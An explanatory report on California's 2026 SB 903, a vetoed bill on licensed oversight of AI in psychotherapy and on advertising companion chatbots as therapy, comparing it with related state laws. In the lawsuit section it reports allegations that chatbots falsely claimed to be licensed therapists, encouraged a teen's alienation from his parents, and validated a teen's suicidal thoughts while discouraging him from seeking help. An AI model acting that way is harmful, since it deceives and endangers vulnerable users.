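# California's SB 903: licensed oversight of AI in psychotherapy

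## California law on therapy and chatbots before 2026

SB 903, a 2026 California bill by State Senator Steve Padilla, would have barred AI from certain clinical acts in psychotherapy, such as making therapeutic decisions or diagnoses, unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved them. It would also have barred anyone from advertising companion chatbots as therapy. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 903*, 2026).

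When Padilla introduced the bill that January, California already had long-standing licensing laws governing who may practice psychotherapy, as well as three recent statutes on AI in health care and on chatbots.

### Who may practice psychotherapy

California licenses psychotherapists through several boards in its Department of Consumer Affairs rather than through a single psychotherapy license. The Board of Psychology licenses psychologists. The Board of Behavioral Sciences licenses marriage and family therapists, clinical social workers, professional clinical counselors and educational psychologists. One of the state's two medical boards licenses psychiatrists, who are physicians, and the Board of Registered Nursing licenses psychiatric nurses. According to the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on April 13, licensees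 have completed the required education, supervised experience and examinations. They must also tell patients that they hold a license, and anyone can look up a license or file a complaint online.

Section 2903 of California's Business and Professions Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 2903* (2026), forbids anyone without a license to practice psychology and counts psychotherapy among the methods of psychology. Counsel Stack's *California § 4980.30* (2026) contains a similar rule against practicing or advertising marriage and family therapy without a license. Section 2052, the equivalent for medicine, applies to anyone who diagnoses or treats a physical or mental condition without authorization. Violators of that section face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in county jail, or both.

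The boards also have milder tools, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). That board's executive officer can fine an unlicensed practitioner up to $5,000. A board with probable cause can order someone to stop advertising unlicensed services and to disconnect the telephone number in the advertisement, a remedy better suited to a directory listing than to an app.

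Under section 2902 (Counsel Stack, *California § 2902*, 2026), people who describe their services with a word such as "psychological," "psychotherapy" or "psychotherapist" are representing themselves as psychologists, which only a licensee may do. The section does not list "therapy" or "therapist" on their own, and this omission matters for chatbots.

Lawmakers wrote all of these rules with human practitioners in mind. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), only a licensed natural person may practice medicine, so AI may not diagnose or treat a patient or represent itself as a physician. A physician may still use AI as a tool if the treatment meets the standard of care, meaning the skill and care that other reasonably careful physicians would show in the same circumstances. The state's Medical Practice Act does not require the physician to tell the patient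 that AI was used.

### AB 3030, AB 489 and SB 243

Assembly Bill (AB) 3030 partly fills that last gap. It has applied since January 1, 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025) in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*. The law covers health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. According to the text in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), each such message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer goes at the top of a letter or email, stays on display throughout an online chat or video, and is spoken at the start and end of an audio message. The law exempts messages about scheduling and billing, and any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

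Much of psychotherapy falls outside AB 3030. The law defines a physician's office as the office of a physician in solo practice, and a group practice as two or more physicians, so it appears not to cover a psychologist or family therapist in private practice unless the practice counts as a clinic. It also does not cover a company that sells a chatbot directly to the public. Where the law applies, it requires only disclosure. It does not require the patient's consent or limit what the AI may tell a patient once the disclaimer is in place.

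The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends the rules on professional titles to AI systems. Newsom signed AB 489 on October 11, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It makes every existing ban on using a protected professional term without a license enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the term in its advertising or functioning. It also forbids any term or phrase implying that a licensed human is providing the AI's care, advice, reports or assessments. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and the "appropriate" licensing board can seek an injunction or restraining order.

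AB 489 restricts claims to be licensed. An app that says it is software and then coaches a user through a course of treatment for depression has not implied that a licensed human is present. Product names are a harder case. A company that called its chatbot a "psychotherapist" would be using a word on the protected list in section 2902. *Senator Padilla Introduces Protections from Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, gives Therabot, Wysa, TherapyAI, TherapistGPT and "Abby-Your AI Therapist" as examples of "AI Therapists," but none of those names contains a word from that list. A board could still argue that "therapist" implies a licensed human, though putting "AI" in front of it weakens the argument.

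SB 243, also Padilla's, became law two days after AB 489. It concerns companion chatbots, meaning chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and it puts duties on the operators who make them available in California. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator must

- notify users that the chatbot is not human, wherever a reasonable person might be misled;
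- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service;
- warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors;
- report each year, from July 1, 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and on how many crisis referrals it made.

When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the user is interacting with AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

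The boards enforce AB 489, but a person injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The National Law Review described California as the first state to attach such a right to safety requirements for companion chatbots. SB 243 does not address therapy, however, so an operator could comply with it while its chatbot offered to treat a user's anxiety with no licensed professional involved.

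### Why lawmakers wanted more

Padilla introduced SB 903 on January 21, 2026, twenty days after AB 489 took effect and before anyone could know how well that law worked. The case for SB 903 rested mainly on what AB 489 left out. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903* (2026) said AB 489 made it "crystal clear" that the title laws apply to AI, but reported concerns that many mental health chatbots still operated in a "legal gray area."

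In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), the California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association argued that existing licensing law already prohibits psychotherapy delivered by AI. Section 2903 gives their argument some support, since it forbids offering psychotherapy to the public without a license. But it is hard to show that a given product offers psychotherapy. The Senate business committee noted that many mental health apps make no medical claims, and that companion apps do not claim to address mental health.

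Demand for such products stems from poor access to mental health care. In *Supply and Demand Modeling for California's Behavioral Health Workforce*, the state's Department of Health Care Access and Information (HCAI) projected that in 2025 all 58 counties would be short of every behavioral health role it examined. Padilla's office said nearly one-third of Californians live in areas with too few providers for their population. The Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development cited an American Psychological Association figure, published in January 2024, that 60% of psychologists could not take new patients. That figure covers only one profession, but it appears consistent with the state's projection. Both also fit the Assembly committee's report that nearly half of US adults with mental health needs face barriers to care, including cost and stigma.

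The best available figure for how many people turn to a chatbot instead comes from a poll that KFF, a health policy research organization, conducted from February 24 to March 2, 2026, after Padilla had introduced the bill. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) describes a nationally representative sample of 1,343 US adults, surveyed online and by telephone in English and Spanish. In the past year, 16% had used AI for information or advice about their mental health, compared with 29% for physical health. Most people who used AI for health wanted a quick answer, KFF (2026) reported, but about one in five gave cost or access as a major reason, and that share was larger among young and lower-income users. The use of AI is growing quickly, at least for health in general. A later poll, published in June, found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least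 monthly, up from 17% two years before (KFF, 2026).

These are national figures, and "information or advice" covers much more than therapy. The Assembly committee cited a 2025 study by Tony Rousmaniere and colleagues, in which nearly half of respondents with mental health challenges had used a chatbot for psychological support, and most found it helpful. This is compatible with the KFF result, because the poll covers all adults and the study covers only people who already have difficulties. But the committee doesn't give the study's sample size, so it is hard to know how reliable it is.

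The committee did not treat all of this use as harmful, and it distinguished chatbots designed for therapy from those designed for entertainment. In a 2017 trial with 70 participants, college students who used Woebot, a therapy chatbot with pre-scripted replies, reported less depression after two weeks. Woebot's consumer app reached roughly 1.5 million people before closing in 2025, partly because of trouble with federal marketing authorization. The committee put the effect of therapy chatbots in general at about half that of conventional cognitive behavioral therapy, which aims to change harmful patterns of thought, but its source was a post on a website called Build MVP Fast, so the figure deserves some caution. But in a survey the committee cited from NBC New York, half of the psychiatrists and over 70% of the counselors worried that AI would worsen mental health overall.

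The entertainment chatbots caused more alarm. In December 2024 the American Psychological Association wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, about chatbots that "purport to serve as companions or therapists." The Association argued that states license psychologists to protect consumers, because an unqualified person posing as one can mislead people into trusting bad advice. Since a chatbot posing as a psychologist creates the same danger, it said, the same prohibitions should apply. It asked for these to cover both using a professional title and attempting to behave like a professional. In California, AB 489 covered titles but not conduct.

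The letter cited two lawsuits against Character.ai, a service where users talk with AI-generated characters. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense engagement with a chatbot, alleges that the chatbot falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. The parents of a Texas boy with autism, whom court documents call J.F., allege that chatbot conversations led him to lose 20 pounds and become violent towards them. According to their suit, one character, a fictional psychologist, responded to his account of the family conflict by suggesting that he had been robbed of his childhood.

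In its analysis of July 1, 2026, the Assembly committee also cited a pending suit over the death of Adam Raine, who was 16. The suit alleges that ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into how companies test and monitor companion chatbots. The Senate business committee attributed the inquiry to lawsuits of this kind.

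The allegations, if true, show serious harm, but they are an imperfect argument for a new law on psychotherapy. The events all happened before AB 489 and SB 243. A chatbot that claimed to be a licensed therapist today would violate AB 489, and SB 243 now requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. As the committee describes them, none of the three suits involves a product sold as therapy or a therapist who used AI with a patient.

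The evidence on therapists' own use of AI is a handful of complaints. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences reported in August 2026 that it had received "a few" in the past year. In one case, a client had declined to let a therapist write notes with AI, and the therapist allegedly did so anyway. Another complaint concerned a therapist who accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool, and a third concerned a therapist who used AI to guide the conversation during a session. These are a very small share of the roughly 3,000 complaints a year that the board's workload estimate implies. But AB 3030 covers messages to patients, AB 489 covers professional titles and SB 243 covers companion chatbots, so none of them applies to a therapist's notes or AI prompts during a session.

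## The first version of the bill, January to May 2026

The bill Padilla introduced on January 21 applied both to companies selling AI therapy and to therapists using AI in their practice. Its central rule would have barred any person or company from providing, advertising or offering psychotherapy to the public in California, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducted it. Unlike AB 489, this rule would have covered an app that treated depression with no clinician involved, even if its maker openly called it software.

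A second rule limited the licensed professionals themselves. According to the January text in the California Legislature's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2026), they could not have allowed AI to

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate therapeutically with clients, unless the product had approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and complied with the federal health privacy law HIPAA;
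- generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The bill would still have let professionals use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary support, such as drafting notes. Patients would have had to agree in writing before AI recorded or transcribed a session. The Department of Consumer Affairs could have imposed fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

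The central rule depended on the word "conducted," which the bill did not define. If a company employed one psychologist to oversee a chatbot with thousands of users, it is unclear whether that psychologist would have been conducting the users' therapy. Senator Steve Padilla's office described the test as whether a licensed professional "is responsible for the care," which is easier to meet. The company in this example would probably have broken the bill's rules anyway, because the second rule kept AI out of therapeutic conversations unless the FDA had approved the product.

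### The sponsors and their case

Three organizations sponsored the bill in January: the California Psychological Association, the California Behavioral Health Association, and the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists. By the first Senate hearing, on April 13, the National Union of Healthcare Workers had joined them. In its analysis, the Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development also listed the California Board of Psychology as a co-sponsor. This looks like a mistake, since the committee names the Psychological Association instead elsewhere in the analysis.

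The sponsors' main argument was about accountability. Scott Parker, who heads the Psychological Association, said in Senator Steve Padilla's January announcement that decisions affecting people's emotional wellbeing should stay with professionals who are trained, regulated and responsible for the patient. In a joint letter to the Senate committee, sponsors argued that the bill would tie therapy to licensed people who answer to a state board. In a later statement from Padilla's office, Ben Eichert of the healthcare workers' union similarly called for "meaningful human oversight" in every high-stakes use of AI.

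The Psychological Association and the family therapists also argued, in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that AI tools rely on statistical patterns and cannot reliably spot a crisis or the subtle cues that clinicians learn to detect. The Behavioral Health Association's chief executive, Le Ondra Clark Harvey, was more positive about AI, wanting it to support the relationship between clinician and client without replacing it. Clark Harvey also said that patients deserved transparency and informed consent.

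I'd expect the accountability argument to last longer than the one about ability.

Better models could disprove the claim that chatbots miss cues, but a chatbot would still have no license to lose, however good it became. All four sponsors represent people or organizations that provide care, so they had a commercial as well as a clinical interest in the rule.

### The Illinois model and Nevada's alternative

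Padilla modeled SB 903 on an Illinois law of August 2025, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Padilla's fact sheet, which the Medical Board of California quoted, said that California "must build on this model." The California Board of Behavioral Sciences attached the Illinois act to its May analysis of the bill. California's central rule matches the Illinois one almost word for word, as do the definitions of peer support and religious counseling and most of the list of things that AI may not do.

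The Illinois act also allows a fine of up to $10,000 per violation. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations and sets the fine after a hearing, based on the degree of harm. The biggest difference between the Illinois act and California's January bill was California's exception for FDA-approved products. Illinois does not let licensed professionals use AI for therapeutic communication with clients at all.

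The bill also inherited some of the Illinois act's uncertainties. The Medical Board quoted a December 2025 article by Szoke, Pridgen and Held, who found it unclear whether AI-generated session summaries, education about a patient's condition, or warnings that a patient is at risk count as therapeutic communication. The board also doubted that enough time had passed to judge the effects of the Illinois act, which was less than six months old when Padilla introduced SB 903.

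By contrast, Nevada's AB 406, in force since July 1, 2025, directly regulates the companies that provide AI systems. They may not claim that a system is a therapist or can provide mental health care, and they may not offer one "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $15,000. Regulating providers avoids the question of who "conducts" a chatbot's therapy, but the law probably leaves out general-purpose chatbots because their makers did not program them specifically for therapy.

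Nevada is stricter than Illinois with clinicians. Nevada clinicians may use AI only for administrative tasks, and must independently check the accuracy of certain AI-generated material, such as session notes. A clinician who breaks these rules commits unprofessional conduct and faces discipline from the licensing board. The law also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counselors, psychologists and social workers.

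### The April 7 amendments

Padilla's first amendments kept the central rule but made the bill's enforcement provisions less like those in Illinois's law. They removed the $10,000 fine and transferred enforcement from the Department of Consumer Affairs to the licensing boards, which could have sought injunctions.

Several other changes made the bill stricter. Its limits on AI now applied to any person or company providing psychotherapy, not only to licensed professionals as in the January text. The bill now prohibited using AI to assess a person's symptoms to decide how urgently they needed psychotherapy. It also added diagnoses and assessment results to the list of things a professional had to review and approve. A new clause barred companies from training AI models on any data obtained from psychotherapy.

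The amendments also replaced the exception for FDA-approved products. The new exception would have allowed AI to communicate therapeutically with clients if it was consistent with FDA guidance on low-risk wellness products or clinical support software, and complied with HIPAA. ATA Action, a telehealth advocacy group, objected that clinicians would no longer be able to safely prescribe digital treatments that the FDA had cleared. The June 8 amendments restored the requirement for FDA approval.

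Teladoc Health, a telehealth company, told the Senate business committee that licensed providers should decide which tools suit their patients. It gave the example of an AI-powered journal that patients use for guided check-ins. There is some evidence for such tools. The Assembly privacy committee later cited a 2024 study by Christel Lynne Chang and colleagues, in which people who used the chatbot Wysa between sessions were three times more likely to complete their therapy sessions. But people who choose to use such a tool may already be more committed to therapy.

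Teladoc also saw a conflict between SB 243's suicide protocol, which depends on recognizing that a user is in distress, and SB 903's ban on letting AI detect mental states. The conflict was narrower than Teladoc suggested, because SB 903's ban applied only when someone was providing psychotherapy or assessing a person's need for it. Most companion chatbots don't officially do either.

The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, focused on the training ban. They argued that it could halt the development of better tools and that it fit poorly with existing state and federal privacy laws on health data.

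### The two core definitions

The bill depended on two definitions. The definition of "psychotherapy services" determined which services the bill covered. The definition of "psychotherapeutic communication" helped separate clinical work from support tasks, since neither administrative nor supplementary support could involve such communication.

The enrolled text, reproduced by GovBuddy, defines psychotherapy services as "services provided to diagnose or treat an individual's mental health ..." The definition excludes religious counseling and peer support.

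The bill defines psychotherapeutic communication as "any verbal, nonverbal, or written interaction in a clinical ..." whose purpose is "diagnosing or treating a mental health or substance use disorder or concern." One of its examples is working with a client on a treatment plan. The definition excludes "general wellness education, instruction, or guidance" that aims to promote overall health and well-being and not to diagnose or treat a specific disorder or concern.

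Both definitions have had this wording since June 8. The earlier versions were much broader. In April, psychotherapy services included anything provided to "improve" a person's mental health condition. Psychotherapeutic communication included any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that was meant to "address" someone's emotional concerns, with reassurance and empathy among the examples. A clinic's scheduling chatbot that comforted an anxious patient might have met that definition. The earlier wording came from Illinois. The exclusion for general wellness guidance was added in June.

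Two examples show where the final definitions draw the line:

- A psychologist gives a patient with panic disorder a chatbot that guides the patient through exposure exercises between sessions. This is part of a psychotherapy service, and the chatbot's messages are psychotherapeutic communication, because their purpose is to treat the disorder.
- A clinic's chatbot sends everyone on its mailing list tips on sleep and exercise. This falls outside both definitions. If the psychologist used the same tips to treat a patient's depression, they would fall inside, because the test is the purpose of the message.

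The definitions do not quite match, because communication can be about a "disorder or concern" but services must be for a disorder. Under a literal reading, counseling a couple about their marriage would not be a psychotherapy service if neither partner had a disorder, even though a licensed family therapist might do it every day.

In the spring, the Medical Board pointed out that the bill's definition of services included prescribing medication. It suggested using the American Psychological Association's definition, which covers treatment mainly through communication and interaction. The final wording still covers any treatment for a mental health disorder, including drugs.

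### The Board of Behavioral Sciences' criticisms

At a committee meeting of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences in January, practitioners and others asked for clear guidance on using AI. Board staff initially recommended supporting the bill outright, but the committee wanted changes, and on May 8 the full Board voted to "support if amended."

The Board's main criticism was that the bill only implied that licensed professionals could use AI. One section defined "use of artificial intelligence" as using AI to assist with administrative or supplementary support. Another allowed people to use AI only to the extent that the use met the bill's requirements, then listed what AI could not do. A therapist who wanted to know whether AI could draft progress notes had to combine these provisions with the separate definition of supplementary support. The Board thought this structure might be "too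 subtle" and suggested listing the permitted and forbidden uses for licensed professionals in one section and those for everyone else in another.

The problem seems to have arisen when California adapted the Illinois act, which defines "permitted use of artificial intelligence" in a section with that heading. SB 903 moved the definition into its general list of terms and dropped the word "permitted," which turned a permission into a definition.

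The Assembly privacy committee later noticed a more serious consequence of the definition. If "use of artificial intelligence" meant only support tasks, the bill's restrictions on use might not apply to handing psychotherapy over to AI entirely. In April the central rule would still have prevented such a handover, but the June 8 amendments removed that rule. Padilla replaced the definition with an express permission on July 2.

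The Board also questioned the definition of supplementary support. The definition listed four tasks, but only the analysis of data about clients' progress was "subject to review" by a licensed professional. The Board wanted the bill to require that a professional actually review the analysis, and asked whether the other three tasks, which included preparing therapy notes, needed review too. It was also unsure whether patients had to consent to AI support in general or only to recording and transcription. Its other concerns included spoken consent, professions missing from the bill, and which board would have jurisdiction over an unlicensed violator.

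One suggestion from the California Board of Behavioral Sciences would have loosened the bill. The Board asked Padilla to consider expressly allowing apps that teach skills from cognitive behavioral therapy through guided exercises, if a professional supervises their use. It said such apps can help clients who are also seeing a therapist.

### The Medical Board and the Senate vote

The Medical Board of California took a neutral position, which it still held in August. Its staff praised several provisions, including the central rule, which they considered consistent with the existing ban on practicing medicine without a license. But they found the ban on detecting emotions unclear and, given the bill's other limits, possibly unnecessary. They also told the Board it could ask Padilla to remove physicians from the bill if it thought the rules didn't suit medicine. Illinois had already left physicians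 out of its definition of a licensed professional.

These criticisms did not slow the bill in the Senate. Three committees approved it with no votes against. *Mental health professionals* (2026), which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses prepared three days before the full Senate voted, quoted the Board of Behavioral Sciences' view that the bill "would benefit from several clarifying amendments." The Senate nevertheless passed the April 7 text on May 19 by 39 votes to 0, leaving corrections to the Assembly.

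Padilla made the first of those fixes on June 8. The next day, the California Medical Association and California Hospital Association wrote to the Assembly's business committee. Their letter, *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026), credited the changes to "strong collaboration" with Padilla and the sponsors, but both associations still opposed the bill unless he amended it further.

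## The ban on advertising chatbots as therapy, June and July 2026

On June 8, Padilla replaced the bill's central rule, which had barred psychotherapy without a licensed professional, with a narrower rule about advertising. Under the new rule, section 4989.84(a), no person or company could "advertise or otherwise purport to offer psychotherapy services" that companion chatbots provide, which included "claiming the companion chatbot is a therapist or provides therapy." This wording remained unchanged in the enrolled text, which GovBuddy reproduces.

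The old and new rules differed in four ways:

| | April 7 text | June 8 text |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Providing, advertising or offering psychotherapy | Advertising or purporting to offer psychotherapy |
| Means of delivery | Any, including AI | Companion chatbots |
| Audience | The public in California | Not specified |
| Exception | A licensed professional conducts the services | None |

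Most of these changes weakened the rule. An AI product that treated people without advertising the fact would have broken the April rule but not the June one. The June rule also left out unlicensed human therapists, though existing licensing law already covers them.

Losing the exception made the rule stricter in one respect. The April version of the bill would have let a clinic advertise a chatbot's services if a licensed professional "conducted" them. From June, the bill would have banned the advertisement regardless of supervision.

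The June text exempted FDA-cleared tools from the whole bill, but the July 2 amendments removed that exemption. Under the enrolled text, a clinic could have let an FDA-approved chatbot talk with patients as part of their treatment if it complied with HIPAA, but apparently could not have advertised the chatbot as therapy if it counted as a companion chatbot. This restriction may have been unintended. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the broad exemption "swallows" the narrower one for chatbots that talk with patients, but did not discuss the effect on advertising.

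### The definition of "companion chatbot"

The June text did not define "companion chatbot." On July 2, Padilla adopted the definition in SB 243, the 2025 law on the duties of chatbot operators. That definition covers an AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "adaptive, human-like responses." The system must also be able to meet a user's social needs, for example by showing human-like traits and keeping up a relationship across conversations.

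SB 243 excludes some bots from the definition:

- bots that companies use only for customer service, business operations, technical assistance, internal research, or productivity and analysis related to source information;
- bots in video games, if they can discuss only the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice-activated speakers, if they do not sustain a relationship over many interactions and are unlikely to provoke an emotional response.

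According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 243, the bill lost some of its support because of amendments that exempted smart speakers and video games and replaced outside audits with self-reporting.

A clinic's appointment bot would probably fall under the first exclusion. None of the exclusions would have exempted a company selling a chatbot for emotional support.

The definition was still an awkward fit for a rule about therapy. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis, described that law's target as the "emotional manipulation risks" of companion chatbots. The definition therefore depends on whether a chatbot can act as a companion, not on whether it treats anyone.

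The definition is broad in one respect, because a chatbot only has to be capable of meeting social needs, whatever its maker intended. A therapy app that chats warmly and remembers last week's conversation would very likely qualify, even if the company never described it as a companion.

The ban might also have missed some therapy products. A program that delivers fixed lessons in a neutral tone, or a chatbot that remembers nothing about the user between sessions, may not meet anyone's social needs. Their makers could then have advertised them as "AI therapy" without breaking section 4989.84(a), whereas the April rule covered all AI.

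The Senate floor analysis of the August text separates "scripted" mental health apps, such as Wysa and Woebot, from generative chatbots "also known as companion apps," such as Replika. Yet Padilla's office had listed Wysa among the five "AI Therapists" it used to justify the bill. The analysis is not a legal interpretation, and Wysa might still meet the statutory definition. If it did not, the advertising ban would not have covered one of the products that the office had named.

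### The claim and the conversation

Section 4989.84(a) would have forbidden advertising a chatbot as therapy, but it would not expressly have forbidden the chatbot's conversations with users. If two companies sold identical chatbots and only one advertised its product as therapy, only that company would have broken this rule.

Padilla described the bill more broadly. In a statement that the Assembly's floor analysis quoted in August, the senator said it would stop companies from "advertising or providing 'therapy'" without a licensed professional. Nobody seems to have updated the statement after June 8. The same sentence appears in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis for its April 20 hearing, when the bill still forbade providing therapy.

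The Assembly's analysts similarly wrote that the bill would prohibit companion chatbots "from being used to provide psychotherapy." News coverage varied. Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk* reported that the bill would prohibit AI from "providing or advertising" therapy. Route Fifty's *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice, California lawmakers try to set some limits* (2026) described a ban on advertising chatbots as therapy, and separately reported that Padilla intended to let AI support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy.

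Padilla's description had some basis, because other parts of the bill could have restricted the conversation. From July 2, the bill would have let anyone who "provides or facilitates" psychotherapy services use AI only for support tasks, with some exceptions. A company whose chatbot treated users' depression was arguably providing psychotherapy services, and the treatment was not a support task. The Medical Board of California seems to have read the July text this way. Its August summary listed the ban on advertising separately from a ban on offering psychotherapy through AI, except as the bill or other laws allowed.

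This route was less direct than the April rule. The company could have replied that it provided only conversation, not psychotherapy. A licensing board would then have had to prove that the service's purpose was to diagnose or treat a disorder. The board would mainly have needed the advertisement to enforce the advertising rule.

### Four cases

The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's list of products includes "Abby-Your AI Therapist." If the app is a companion chatbot, its name alone would probably have broken the rule, because it claims that the chatbot is a therapist. The company's openness about using AI would not have been a defense. The names TherapyAI and TherapistGPT, also on the list, raise the same problem. For Therabot and Wysa, more would have depended on the rest of the advertising.

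The rule seems to cover the company's app even if the app merely chats and treats no disorder. The company could have argued that the rule's first sentence applies only when companion chatbots provide psychotherapy services, but to "purport" to offer something includes offering it falsely, and the second sentence treats the claim itself as a violation.

Renaming the app "your AI coach" would have made the case harder to decide. The bill defined psychotherapy services as services to diagnose or treat a disorder, so an advertisement promising that the coach "treats your depression" would still have purported to offer them, while a promise to help users feel calmer probably would not have.

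The second case is a character named "Psychologist" on an entertainment service such as Character.ai. AB 489 already covers much of this case, because "psychologist" is a protected title and the law applies to its use in an AI system's advertising or functioning. It is less clear whether section 4989.84(a) applies. The name contains neither "therapist" nor "therapy," but the section's second sentence only gives examples of forbidden claims. A character whose profile invites users to work through their trauma comes much closer to offering treatment than a psychologist in an interactive detective story, who offers none.

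It is also unclear who would have been making the claim. If a user created and named the character, a board would have had to decide whether the user, the company or both had purported to offer psychotherapy.

Another problem is that the rule in the June text may not have covered claims made by a chatbot itself. The chatbot in the Sewell Setzer lawsuit, for example, allegedly claimed to be a licensed therapist. The Assembly privacy committee's summary of the text suggests that the rule covered such statements, since it refers to "the companion chatbot claiming it is a therapist." But the rule applied to claims by an "individual, corporation, or entity," and a chatbot is probably none of these. A board could have argued that a company makes claims through its product's output. AB 489 avoids the need for this argument by expressly covering how an AI system functions, but Padilla did not add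 similar words to SB 903.

In the third case, someone asks a general assistant such as ChatGPT how to cope with anxiety, and it suggests breathing exercises. The assistant may well count as a companion chatbot, because it can hold a friendly conversation, may remember earlier ones, and is not used "only" for productivity or research. The company still would not have broken section 4989.84(a), even if the answers went on for months and came to resemble treatment, because answering questions is not advertising therapy.

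The rule would therefore have left out much of what people do with chatbots. Padilla's own office cited a Harvard Business Review report that therapy and companionship were among the most popular uses of ChatGPT. Newsom raised the opposite concern in his veto message, that the bill's definition of psychotherapy services would capture general-purpose AI. That concern seems overstated for section 4989.84(a), which would have affected a general assistant only if someone presented it as therapy.

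Some versions of this case are harder. If the user asked the assistant to act as a therapist and it agreed, the same question would arise about a chatbot's own words. The company might also run an advertisement in which a customer talks through panic attacks with the assistant. The bill offered no test for deciding whether such an advertisement purports to offer treatment or just shows a helpful conversation, and the answer would depend on the details.

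A wellness app that said it was not therapy would probably have complied with section 4989.84(a) if the rest of its marketing matched the disclaimer. It might also have qualified for the bill's exemption for self-help materials, which likewise depended on not purporting to offer psychotherapy services. The bill's exclusion for general wellness guidance would have been less useful because it applied to psychotherapeutic communication, while the advertising rule used the term "psychotherapy services."

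The bill had no rule on disclaimers, so it is uncertain whether an app's headline could have promised relief from clinical depression if small print at the bottom of the page said the app was not a substitute for therapy. In August, staff at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences had similar doubts about apps that teach skills from cognitive behavioral therapy. They believed the bill had not addressed the Board's request to consider allowing these apps, unless the apps counted as self-help materials.

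Even a clear answer would have left companies an easy way to comply. According to the Senate's floor analysis, apps such as Woebot and Wysa already use techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy without making medical claims. A company could have kept such techniques and removed the word "therapy" from its website. Section 4989.84(a) would then have changed only what users believed about the product. That could still have helped if, as the American Psychological Association feared, people trust bad advice more readily when they think it comes from a therapist.

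### Whether existing law already forbade this

The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association objected that licensing laws already prohibit psychotherapy delivered by AI. In the letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted on July 1, they pointed out that these laws forbid anyone without the right license from providing or advertising a licensed service. They called the provision "likely duplicative" and warned that it could have unintended consequences for those laws. They had proposed deleting several parts of the section.

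Existing law gives this argument considerable support. Section 2052, the ban on unlicensed medicine, also applies to people who only advertise treatment for a mental condition, and similar bans cover advertising for clinical counseling and for marriage and family therapy. In January 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta issued a legal advisory on AI in health care stating that California law "does not allow delegation of the practice of medicine to AI." The Assembly's floor analysis quoted the advisory.

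A chatbot that introduces itself as an AI therapist, and says it is not human and has no license, is a good test of the objection. AB 489 probably does not cover it, because the chatbot denies being a licensed human and uses no word reserved for psychologists.

A board would then have to rely on the laws against unlicensed practice and advertising, which lawmakers wrote for human practitioners. To prove unlicensed practice, the board would need to show that the conversations amounted to psychotherapy or treatment and that the company was responsible for them, which would probably require transcripts and expert evidence. To prove unlicensed advertising, it would need to show that calling a product an "AI therapist" advertises treatment for a mental condition or one of the services that the other laws protect. A board could well win either case, but neither is certain.

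The same case would have been much simpler under section 4989.84(a). The board would have had to show that the product was a companion chatbot and that the company called it a therapist. It would not have needed to prove what happened in any conversation.

The Assembly's floor analysis gave a different reason for thinking existing law inadequate, citing "uncertainty" over whether the laws on professional titles apply to AI and the companies behind it. This reason was weaker because, as the same analysis acknowledged, AB 489 had already settled the question for companies. The remaining gap concerned products that don't claim a license or imitate a human.

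The associations' objection was therefore stronger against the April rule than against the June one. The April rule largely restated the ban on practicing without a license and explicitly extended it to AI. The June rule dropped the ban on providing therapy, which overlapped most with existing law, and kept the ban on claims, where existing law is least certain. It would still have duplicated existing law in many cases, such as when a company advertised an unlicensed chatbot as a cure for depression.

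Their warning about unintended consequences also deserves some weight. A company selling a therapy program that was not a companion chatbot could have argued that lawmakers, by banning advertising only for companion chatbots, meant to allow it for other kinds of AI. The bill partly addressed this by preserving the licensing boards' power to use any other legal remedy. A board could still have brought a case under the older statutes, but it would have had to deal with that argument first.

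## Permitted uses and patient consent in the July 2026 text

On July 2, Padilla also added a rule, section 4989.83(a), that would have let anyone who "provides or facilitates" psychotherapy services use AI "only to assist in providing administrative support or supplementary support." The use also had to be consistent with the rest of the bill and with other law.

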